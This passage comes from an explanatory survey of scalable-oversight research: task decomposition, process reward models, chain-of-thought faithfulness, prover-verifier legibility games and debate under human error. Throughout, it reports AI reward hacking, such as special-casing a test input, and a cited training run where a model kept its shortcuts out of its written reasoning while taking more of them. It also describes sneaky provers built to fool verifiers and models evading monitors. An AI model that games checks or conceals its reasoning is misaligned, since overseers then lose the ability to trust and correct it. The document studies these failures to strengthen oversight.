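For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the formula gives about a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the whole puzzle right. Without voting, a model with the same error rate would make about a thousand mistakes. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few steps were unusually hard for the model, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

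Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition. They defined a step as one move and put the winning strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. Splitting the puzzle into moves also loses no necessary context, because the strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks determine the next move. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

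Other systems find their own. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call itself or a smaller model on the pieces. The benefit depended on the task:

- **Comparing pairs of entries in a long list.** GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. Writing code without calling other models raised this to 43.9, and three levels of calls raised it to 76.
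- **Answering questions about a large body of code.** GPT-5 scored 24 alone and 58 with code but no calls. Two levels of calls gave 66, but three brought it back to 58. With a second model, Qwen3-Coder, adding one level of calls lowered the score from 66 to 56.

A list can be split because the model can classify each entry separately and a program can combine the results. Questions about code are more likely to depend on how distant parts of the code fit together.

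Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget and found an even wider range of results. In financial analysis, the best team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning game where each action limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. One reason is that a single agent keeps its whole history, while a team has to compress it into messages.

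A model can solve all its subtasks without having chosen the right ones, as Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. To train models to decompose tasks well, they reward a delegation according to how much of the work it organised, but only if the whole task succeeds. This improved results on two benchmarks where a program could check success, but scalable oversight is for tasks that have no such final check.

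### Wentworth's case against factorisation

In a deliberately one-sided rant in 2022, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that everyday economic life had already shown how bad people are at splitting up intellectual problems. He thought HCH, an imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves, resembled an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that most real bureaucrats are honestly trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because good coordination and clear interfaces between jobs are scarce.

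One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a legal expert will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries. Wentworth also expected a large tree to favour persuasive messages over true ones. Someone deep in the tree might report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and readers would keep passing the message up as long as each found it convincing.

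Wei Dai replied that, in economic theory, organisations are inefficient mostly because people have different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though everyone basically shared a goal. People need information about each other's costs even when they want the same thing.

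Rohin Shah thought the relay experiment was weak evidence because he had predicted, before anyone played, that ten-minute turns would be far too short. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He also pointed out that developers could teach one model an elaborate way of working and then use that model in every role, whereas a company has to train each employee. He added that amplification could approximate a far larger tree of workers than the one in any human trial. Wentworth accepted the point about training but thought people should test it now, and said that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

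Small trials with untrained people and shallow trees can't show what a trained system would do. Successful companies are also poor evidence for a scheme in which each worker sees only one piece. They routinely divide difficult work, as when separate teams design a car's battery and steering, but those teams can talk to each other. One commenter who had worked on engineering projects said that ten people designing something together had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. More communication also adds overhead, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that teams of AI agents need structured coordination to limit it.

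Wentworth's examples are mostly about producing a solution, so they count more against HCH and amplification than against debate, where an AI that already understands the whole problem can supply the tree. The film reviews are a bigger problem for debate, because experts who had read the entire text built the trees and the rebuttals, and the judges still lost the context they needed.

### Tasks that split cleanly

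A task can be split up without losing context when each worker's instructions can include everything they need from the rest of the task. This works for a move in the Towers of Hanoi, a list entry that needs a label, a lemma whose statement includes all its assumptions, and a fully specified function in a pull request. It doesn't work for checking whether the whole pull request could expose passwords, if the answer depends on what a distant piece of code writes to a log file. Interpreting irony, following a plot and judging whether a true statement misleads are also hard to split up, because the meaning of a passage can depend on any other part of the text.

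Bowkis and colleagues note that splitting such tasks can still help as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, even though some pieces may remain difficult matters of judgement. To partly remedy the loss of context, Wu and colleagues suggested letting labellers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the original book when something seemed confusing or contradictory. But the sentence about the heroine's hand is neither confusing nor contradictory, so nothing would prompt a labeller to check the book. In a debate, an opponent who had read the whole chapter would have a reason to mention the dance.

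## Process supervision and whether the written steps produced the answer

Process supervision loses less context than splitting a task between workers, because one model writes the whole solution and the annotator has read all the earlier steps before labelling each one. But approving every step shows only that the written argument is sound. The model may have reached its answer some other way, and whether that matters depends on what developers want from the labels.

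### How step labels become a reward

Developers can use a process reward model's scores to choose between finished solutions or to train the model that writes them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues did both with grade-school math problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022).

To choose a solution to each problem, they had a model write 96 and added up the scores of all those that reached the same answer. They then kept the best-scoring solution for the answer with the highest total. In training, the model wrote 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the highest-scoring one until it gave an answer or reached 15 steps. It then learned to imitate these solutions.

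Uesato and colleagues compared this with an outcome reward model, which needs no annotators if the answers are known. Every step in a solution gets the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A sound first step therefore counts as bad if the final answer is wrong.

### The argument for judging steps

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued for process supervision on safety grounds. A sufficiently capable AI that is rewarded for outcomes may find it easier to tamper with the sensor that measures them than to do the work. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed judging each part of a system by whether it does a sensible job in its own role. Developers then don't need to reward the outcome, so the AI has less reason to fake it.

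Uesato and colleagues illustrate the argument with an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If developers reward it for total user satisfaction, it may push people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its merits, a later change in a user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the earlier action. The assistant could still change people's preferences, but training would no longer reward it for doing so.

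This protection requires people to know what a good step looks like. Developers can train an AI to design computer chips by measuring each layout's area and power consumption, but rating its individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to train on results instead, since training a whole system that way can almost always improve any single measure of its results. One commenter on their post doubted that a complicated system of separate parts would be easier to predict than a system trained for a known outcome.

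### The first experiments

For their process reward model, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators each problem, a correct reference solution and the model's solution. The annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

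They measured how often the final answer was wrong. Among solutions with the right answer, they also measured how often at least one step was wrong:

| How the model learned | How they chose the solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
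| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got almost the same number of answers right, but the one rewarded only for answers made far more mistakes in its steps. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

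The outcome reward model did about as well as the one trained on human step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

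The figures for wrong steps are also imprecise. The 19.8 per cent in the first row is an average over raters who were checking grade-school arithmetic. It would be 7.9 per cent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 per cent if one rater was enough.

Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with a study that used competition problems and about 80 times as many labels. They found a clear advantage for process supervision, and their process-supervised system solved 78 per cent of a representative sample of test problems. Choosing carefully which solutions people should label made the labels more useful. The harder problems and larger set of labels may explain why their result favoured process supervision more strongly.

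### Why mathematics suits step labels

A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding good steps encourages much the same behavior as rewarding good answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Mathematical steps are also unusually easy to judge, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still focuses on formal reasoning for this reason. When a model retrieves passages as it reasons, a checker must decide whether each step is logical and whether the passages support it.

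Even in mathematics, what a reward model learns from easy problems transfers poorly to hard ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets of grade-school and competition mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares many such models on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. A model trained on the labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 68.2 out of 100 on grade-school problems but 44.3 on the hardest set.

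### Rewards from answers and labels from models

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get without step labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, a program rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for matching the known answer or writing code that ran correctly, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Nothing rewarded the quality of individual steps. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from selected examples of reasoning and, in a later stage, from a reward model trained on preferences.

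*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models after trying them early on. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a model trained against a learned scorer ends up reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

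The size of the steps affects a solution's score because Lightman and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each step is correct. If a solution had 20 steps and each got 99 per cent, it would score about 82 per cent. If the model merged those steps in pairs and each merged step also got 99 per cent, the score would rise to about 90 per cent, although the steps would be harder to check.

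*VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using process reward models as the main reward, because models trained directly on their scores can exploit flaws in the reward model. Even if people labelled every step in the original data correctly, training pushes the model being trained towards new steps that the reward model scores too highly.

These results are evidence against step labels mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer, and those are the tasks where human oversight needs the least help. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that tasks remain a challenge when a reliable reward is hard to build.

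Researchers who still want step labels often get them from models. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This needs no annotators, but Fan and colleagues point out that a step can lead to a right answer without being correct. For example, the step "There are 2 days in a day" would probably score well, because nearly every continuation would multiply six by two.

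Fan and colleagues trained a model to check steps without using human labels or copying those of a stronger model. The model read a solution, wrote out its reasoning, labelled every step and then judged whether the whole solution was right. The reward depended only on that final verdict. After training on about 3,200 solutions, the model's average ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5, although it started from a different base. The gain was much smaller on agents' work, where the accuracy of Fan and colleagues' model at finding the first error rose from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

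The method still depends on knowing which solutions are right. For a task with no answer key, developers would have to hope that skill at spotting bad steps in mathematics transfers to that task, and the results for agents suggest that much of it doesn't.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes avoiding a learned scorer where possible. When a step uses a known operation, a program checks that the step's input and output are of the kinds the operation declares. This would catch a step that returns text where a number belongs, but it could miss a step that returns the wrong number.

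### When the writing leaves out the reason

All these methods assess the text. The correspondence condition requires the text to show the steps that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that the text might not show them, because most of the reasoning happens inside the network. They thought this caution was especially important where a model might have reason to deceive.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* calls a chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes before answering, fully faithful if it captures the model's underlying reasoning and leaves out no significant part. It is an open question whether any model meets that standard, but a chain of thought can be useful without meeting it. OpenAI found that a frontier model often openly described plans to subvert its task. A weaker model, GPT-4o, was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read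 this reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Suppose a coding model makes a failing test pass by adding a special case for the test's exact input. If it writes "I'll just return the expected value here", a monitor can catch it. But the model could also write a sensible account of how the function should work and add the special case anyway, and an annotator could correctly approve every sentence of that account.

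*Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, from the 2023 course in Paris, suggests that process supervision might reduce this kind of mismatch. In the version it describes, people supervise steps they can understand, and developers avoid training the system end to end on results. But if developers reward reasoning just for looking good, a model can improve its score by changing its written steps without changing how it reaches its answer.

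### A penalty that taught a model to say less

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

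If the features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where Google had removed the scorer's access to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

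The figures come from one small run, so they don't show how often other models leave shortcuts out of their written steps. They also depend on recognising shortcuts from the solution itself, so a shortcut that leaves no trace in the solution or the steps wouldn't be counted.

How well a model can control its written reasoning also matters, since a model with more control could leave more out. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist yet.

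### When a task is too hard without writing

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out steps. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, for example, it would probably have to write down intermediate results and use them, so its answer would depend partly on the written steps.

Fan and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that judges whether a solution is right. Let R be what the network has worked out from reading the solution, before it writes anything, and let Z be the thoughts it then writes. D is whether the solution is right, and P is the probability that the model's verdict is wrong. Then

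I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(P).

The left side is how many bits of information the writing reveals about D beyond what R already contained. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D before the writing, and h(P) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability P.

Suppose reading the solution leaves the model with a 50 per cent chance of being right, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its verdict after writing is right 95 per cent of the time, h(P) is about 0.29, so the writing must carry at least 0.71 bits. If the model could already be 95 per cent sure from reading alone, the bound is zero and the writing could have contributed nothing to the verdict.

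A second inequality concerns the individual steps. If Y stands for which steps are correct, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R).

The last term is how uncertain the outcome would remain if we knew which steps were correct. In mathematics this is close to zero, so the writing must contain some information about the steps. For an agent it may be large, because an action that looked reasonable can still lead to failure, and then the theorem may guarantee nothing.

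Even in mathematics, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. D has only two values, so the bound can never exceed one bit. Locating the first error in a 20-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take more than four bits. A thought containing only "something here is wrong" could satisfy the theorem without identifying the bad step. The theorem also doesn't require the information to be written in a form people can read.

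The argument is therefore most reassuring for long calculations that the model can't do without writing out the steps. It is less reassuring about a decision to cheat, which may take little thought. A model could write out all the difficult parts of its work and never mention that it added a special case for one test. As models improve, they will probably also be able to work out more without writing it down.

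METR (2025) tested whether models can hide reasoning from a monitor, but couldn't use the test on reasoning models such as o3 and considered one of the test's tasks unrealistic.

### Checking a derivation and supervising how a model thinks

A mathematician who guesses a theorem and later finds a proof has still proved it. If a reader checks every step and the steps establish the conclusion, it doesn't matter how the author first came to believe it. Likewise, developers who use a process reward model to choose the best of 96 written solutions only need the chosen solution to be correct, so the correspondence condition doesn't apply.

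It does apply when people use the steps to learn how a model thinks, for example to predict what it will do on the next pull request. The special case might do no harm in today's code, but a model that adds one whenever a test is difficult will eventually do damage. Reviewers won't discover that habit by checking the model's explanations if the explanations leave it out.

The safety argument about user satisfaction falls between these cases. An annotator who rates an action, such as deleting a file, is judging something the model did. But when the annotator rates the model's stated reason for the action, the protection depends on that reason being the real one.

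Developers could make the written steps matter more by using a separate model call for each step and passing only the text to the next call. Step 5 could then depend on step 4 only through the text of step 4. Reasoning within each call would still be hidden, and each call would lack any context the text left out, as in the relay experiment.

Developers could also leave the model's working notes out of the reward and have people or programs check the finished solution. A monitor could still read the notes for signs of cheating. But if developers then trained the model to avoid whatever the monitor flagged, the training would again influence what the model writes in its notes, and the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it there.

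## Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can train a model's finished solutions to be easy to check even if they leave its working notes out of the reward. Legibility training does this with a prover-verifier game, in which a strong model (the prover) writes solutions for a much weaker model (the verifier) to check. Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for both roles in their 2024 experiment on grade-school mathematics.

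### How the game works

The prover tries to convince the verifier of right solutions in its helpful role and of wrong ones in its sneaky role. Each round trains a fresh verifier on solutions that include the earlier sneaky ones, so an old trick is less likely to work again. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, and its only error is multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3.

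The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the prover's other solutions to the same problem. If the helpful prover's solution scores 2 points above that average, it earns 2 points if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover earns 2 points for a wrong solution and loses 2 for a right one. Any solution at or below the average loses 1 point, even if it has the right or wrong answer that the prover was supposed to give.

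This last rule puts convincing the verifier ahead of getting the required answer. When Kirchner and colleagues tried the opposite priority, the two provers developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward they chose, the classifier could do little better than guess by the last round.

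They also proved that an outcome of an idealised version of the game is stable exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. But the proof assumes that provers can use any strategy, and real training may never reach that outcome.

### What the raters could check

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to check by collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution. They excluded four raters who did no better than chance.

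For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get right answers. It became much better at the problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. When the researchers used the game to train the prover, raters became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people.

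The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for right answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two provers' accuracy at 60 and 80 per cent respectively. The comparison may overstate the tax, since stopping the second prover's training earlier would have given less accurate but more readable solutions.

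Most adults could probably solve Shawna's problem faster than they could read a long solution to it. The experiment therefore tested how well people check solutions under time pressure, and is weaker evidence of how well they can check work they couldn't do themselves.

The wrong solutions in the main experiment were also the helpful prover's own mistakes. Raters saw sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten people and a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain part of the fall, but a sneaky prover that got better at hiding errors from people would also lower their accuracy. The main result is good evidence that people found honest work easier to check, but it doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors meant to fool them.

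### Persuasive or legible

Writing is persuasive if readers accept it, and legible if they can tell whether it is right. To separate the two, researchers can show people equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and record how often they accept each kind:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | All solutions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive style | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
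| Legible style | 85% | 15% | 50% | 85% |

These figures are invented, but Kirchner and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions in this way. They also trained a prover that was rewarded only for getting high scores from the verifier, not for being right. Over several rounds the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but raters' accuracy didn't change significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that training for persuasion doesn't make solutions more legible.

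Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds of training, the average rating rose, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. A reader who relies on a general impression would therefore find the later solutions more convincing, even though they still contain a plainly invalid step.

Reward models used in training may not favor legible reasoning either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weak models increasingly long portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak models answered correctly. Scores from three reward models, including one process reward model, had almost no relation to how much the reasoning helped the weak models.

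### When a small model can stand in for a person

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training a model to write solutions a small model could check also made them easier for people to check. One plausible explanation is that a small model can't infer much between one line and the next, so the prover scores better by writing out small steps, which also help people with little time. The prover had also started from human-written mathematics, so it could readily write in a style familiar to people.

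The effect depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, instead of the usual 1,000. In one solution to Shawna's problem, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful notation, then gave the ages in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

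The link can also fail when checking requires knowledge that the reader doesn't have. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge reasoning in which a larger model had planted an error. In competition mathematics, the strong models whose reasoning helped weak ones most also caused the fewest false alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models didn't know the facts they needed. A verifier that did know those facts might train a prover to leave them unexplained, which wouldn't help a person who doesn't know them.

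Some judgements may have no legible justification. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which is easy to do but hard to justify in words.

### A clear solution with a false lemma

A false lemma can survive even when the reader understands every word. Suppose a problem asks how many of the numbers n² + n + 41 are prime as n runs from 0 to 99, and a model writes:

1. No prime below 41 divides any of these numbers.
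2. Each of them is therefore prime.
3. There are 100 values of n, so the answer is 100.

Step 1 is true, and step 3 follows from step 2. But step 2 is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The right answer is 86. A rater who tries n = 0, 1, 2 and 10 gets 41, 43, 47 and 151, which are all prime, and trying any other n below 40 would also give a prime.

Clearer writing wouldn't help, since the lemma is already clear. A correct solution is much harder to read than the wrong one because it has to identify the 14 exceptions and show that the other 86 numbers are prime, which takes a few hundred divisions even with step 1. A child could check any one division, so the existence condition holds, but nobody could check them all in 45 seconds.

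During training, the answer key would show that 100 is wrong, and the verifier might learn to treat the lemma as unreliable. On a problem without a key, a helpful prover that had the lemma wrong could write the same three lines by mistake. A debate opponent could expose the error by pointing to n = 40, but a person reading a single solution has to find the error without help.

### Separating solving from explaining

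Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its reasoning as a readable solution. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning itself, which they thought might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver for accuracy and then freezing it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier without changing the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the ordinary game. They note that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing.

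The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which in the theoretical version of the game gives it an incentive to make them convincing. In the experiment, Kim and Lee took points away when a wrong answer scored above average, which again required an answer key. They removed most of the loss in accuracy, but they didn't test the solutions on people, so they didn't show that human readers still benefited.

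### Whether reasoning is becoming harder to read

Developers train most reasoning models by rewarding right answers, with little or no reward for readable reasoning, and some of the resulting text is strange. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The comment argues that the model's style drifted because nothing kept it close to human writing, and that such text is probably not an efficient private code.

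Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model π as

drift(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language, and the average runs over prompts x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts what people would write. They prove that training on right answers puts no limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that training at the frontier therefore can't preserve readable reasoning without harming performance.

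The second theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but gives a wrong answer with probability ε. Its drift includes the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero, although its reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a right answer after typical human reasoning would mean that the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write reasoning that many people could follow but few would have thought of, as a good teacher does.

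Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, by imitation or by rewarding right answers. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer. Reasoning from Llama and Gemma was harder to follow after training that rewarded right answers, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller suspect that reasoning becomes harder to follow when a model has to learn something new. Three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for this, but if they are right, the effect will be strongest on the hardest problems.

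Reasoning can also become vague without becoming gibberish. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) checked whether another model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. After a model was trained with rewards for right answers, this agreement fell on 17 of 40 tasks. On one matrix-rearranging task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a rough plan. The researchers fixed the problem, without reducing accuracy, by adding a reward for reasoning that was sufficient to reach the answer and that the model used.

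In a similar comparison, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for correctness lowered a legibility score by 2.1 points, while training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. Among the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the most accurate ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped weak models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. These results suggest that legibility often suffers when training doesn't reward it, and that the loss is at least partly avoidable.

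One prominent example of drift was mostly an error. In 2025 a researcher reported that much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was illegible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test on the same 100 science questions with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the share of highly illegible answers fell from 20 per cent to zero. The model also got more questions right, so the first host had probably been running it badly, and the original researcher agreed.

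### Models that prove their answers to a fixed checker

Developers know that a learned verifier is reliable only against the attacks they have tried on it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by training a model to convince a fixed algorithm. With high probability, a self-proving model answers a random question correctly and proves its answer to the algorithm. The guarantee against errors is stronger because, for every question, it limits the chance that any model, however deceptive, gets a wrong answer accepted.

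They demonstrated this with a model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such answers can have very short proofs. For example, a model can prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 by giving three equations, 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53 and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number dividing both must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

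The algorithm can check these facts without knowing how the model found them. But someone had to understand the problem well enough to write the algorithm, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this line of work relies on hand-designed verifiers. For a pull request, developers would first have to state exactly what the software should do, and the resulting proof might be readable only by a machine.

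## How much human error the proposals can absorb

Human judges make mistakes, unlike a hand-written algorithm that checks a greatest common divisor, so no real judge fully meets the judgement condition. The practical question is how many wrong verdicts, and of what kind, a scheme can tolerate before it accepts false claims.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors differ from one person or attempt to the next, so repetition removes most of them. If each judge answers a leaf question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five judges is right 99.1 per cent of the time.

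Systematic errors push most people the same way, so a majority vote can make a wrong verdict more likely. If 60 per cent of people accept that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10p, one person chosen at random is wrong 60 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of 101 people is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests adding redundancy by asking several people or by rephrasing the question. Only rephrasing can help with the bat-and-ball problem. A person who is asked what the bat would cost if the ball cost 10p will probably see that it would cost £1.10, which makes the total £1.20. Polling copies of a model that predicts human verdicts doesn't help either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that shared weights and training data make AI systems' outputs more correlated than different people's.

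The single-AI protocols that check answers at random work only for robust conclusions. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that this is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes anyway and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. It also cites a proof that no single-AI protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle, since some of these computations depend on every answer being right.

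But these protocols compare the AI's report with what people say, not with the truth, so human errors count towards the number of wrong answers a conclusion can tolerate. Suppose a conclusion rests on a fixed list of 10,000 answers and still holds if up to 100 are wrong. If people get 50 of them wrong, the AI can misreport only 50 more. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an AI that exceeds this limit, the verifier needs about 600 random checks, instead of the 300 that would be enough if people made no errors.

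### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes building a margin for human error into debate. Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a huge computation in which the debaters would explore every branch and people would judge every leaf. If people are systematically biased, the full computation can give the wrong answer, and perfect debaters would reach that same wrong answer faster.

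The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and Bob gets an extra power:

1. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate consults the judge on a question in that set, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

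If Alice's false claim depends on questions that people get wrong, Bob can include those questions in his set and supply the right answers, so he doesn't have to persuade the judge to drop a bias.

True claims become harder to defend, because Bob can overwrite correct answers too. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's true claim needs five particular answers in her favour, Bob can win by overwriting one of them. If it needs only a majority of 25 answers, he has to reverse 13 but can overwrite only ten, so Alice wins unless people already get at least three of the 25 wrong. Irving states the general result that, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in a fraction ε of the answers.

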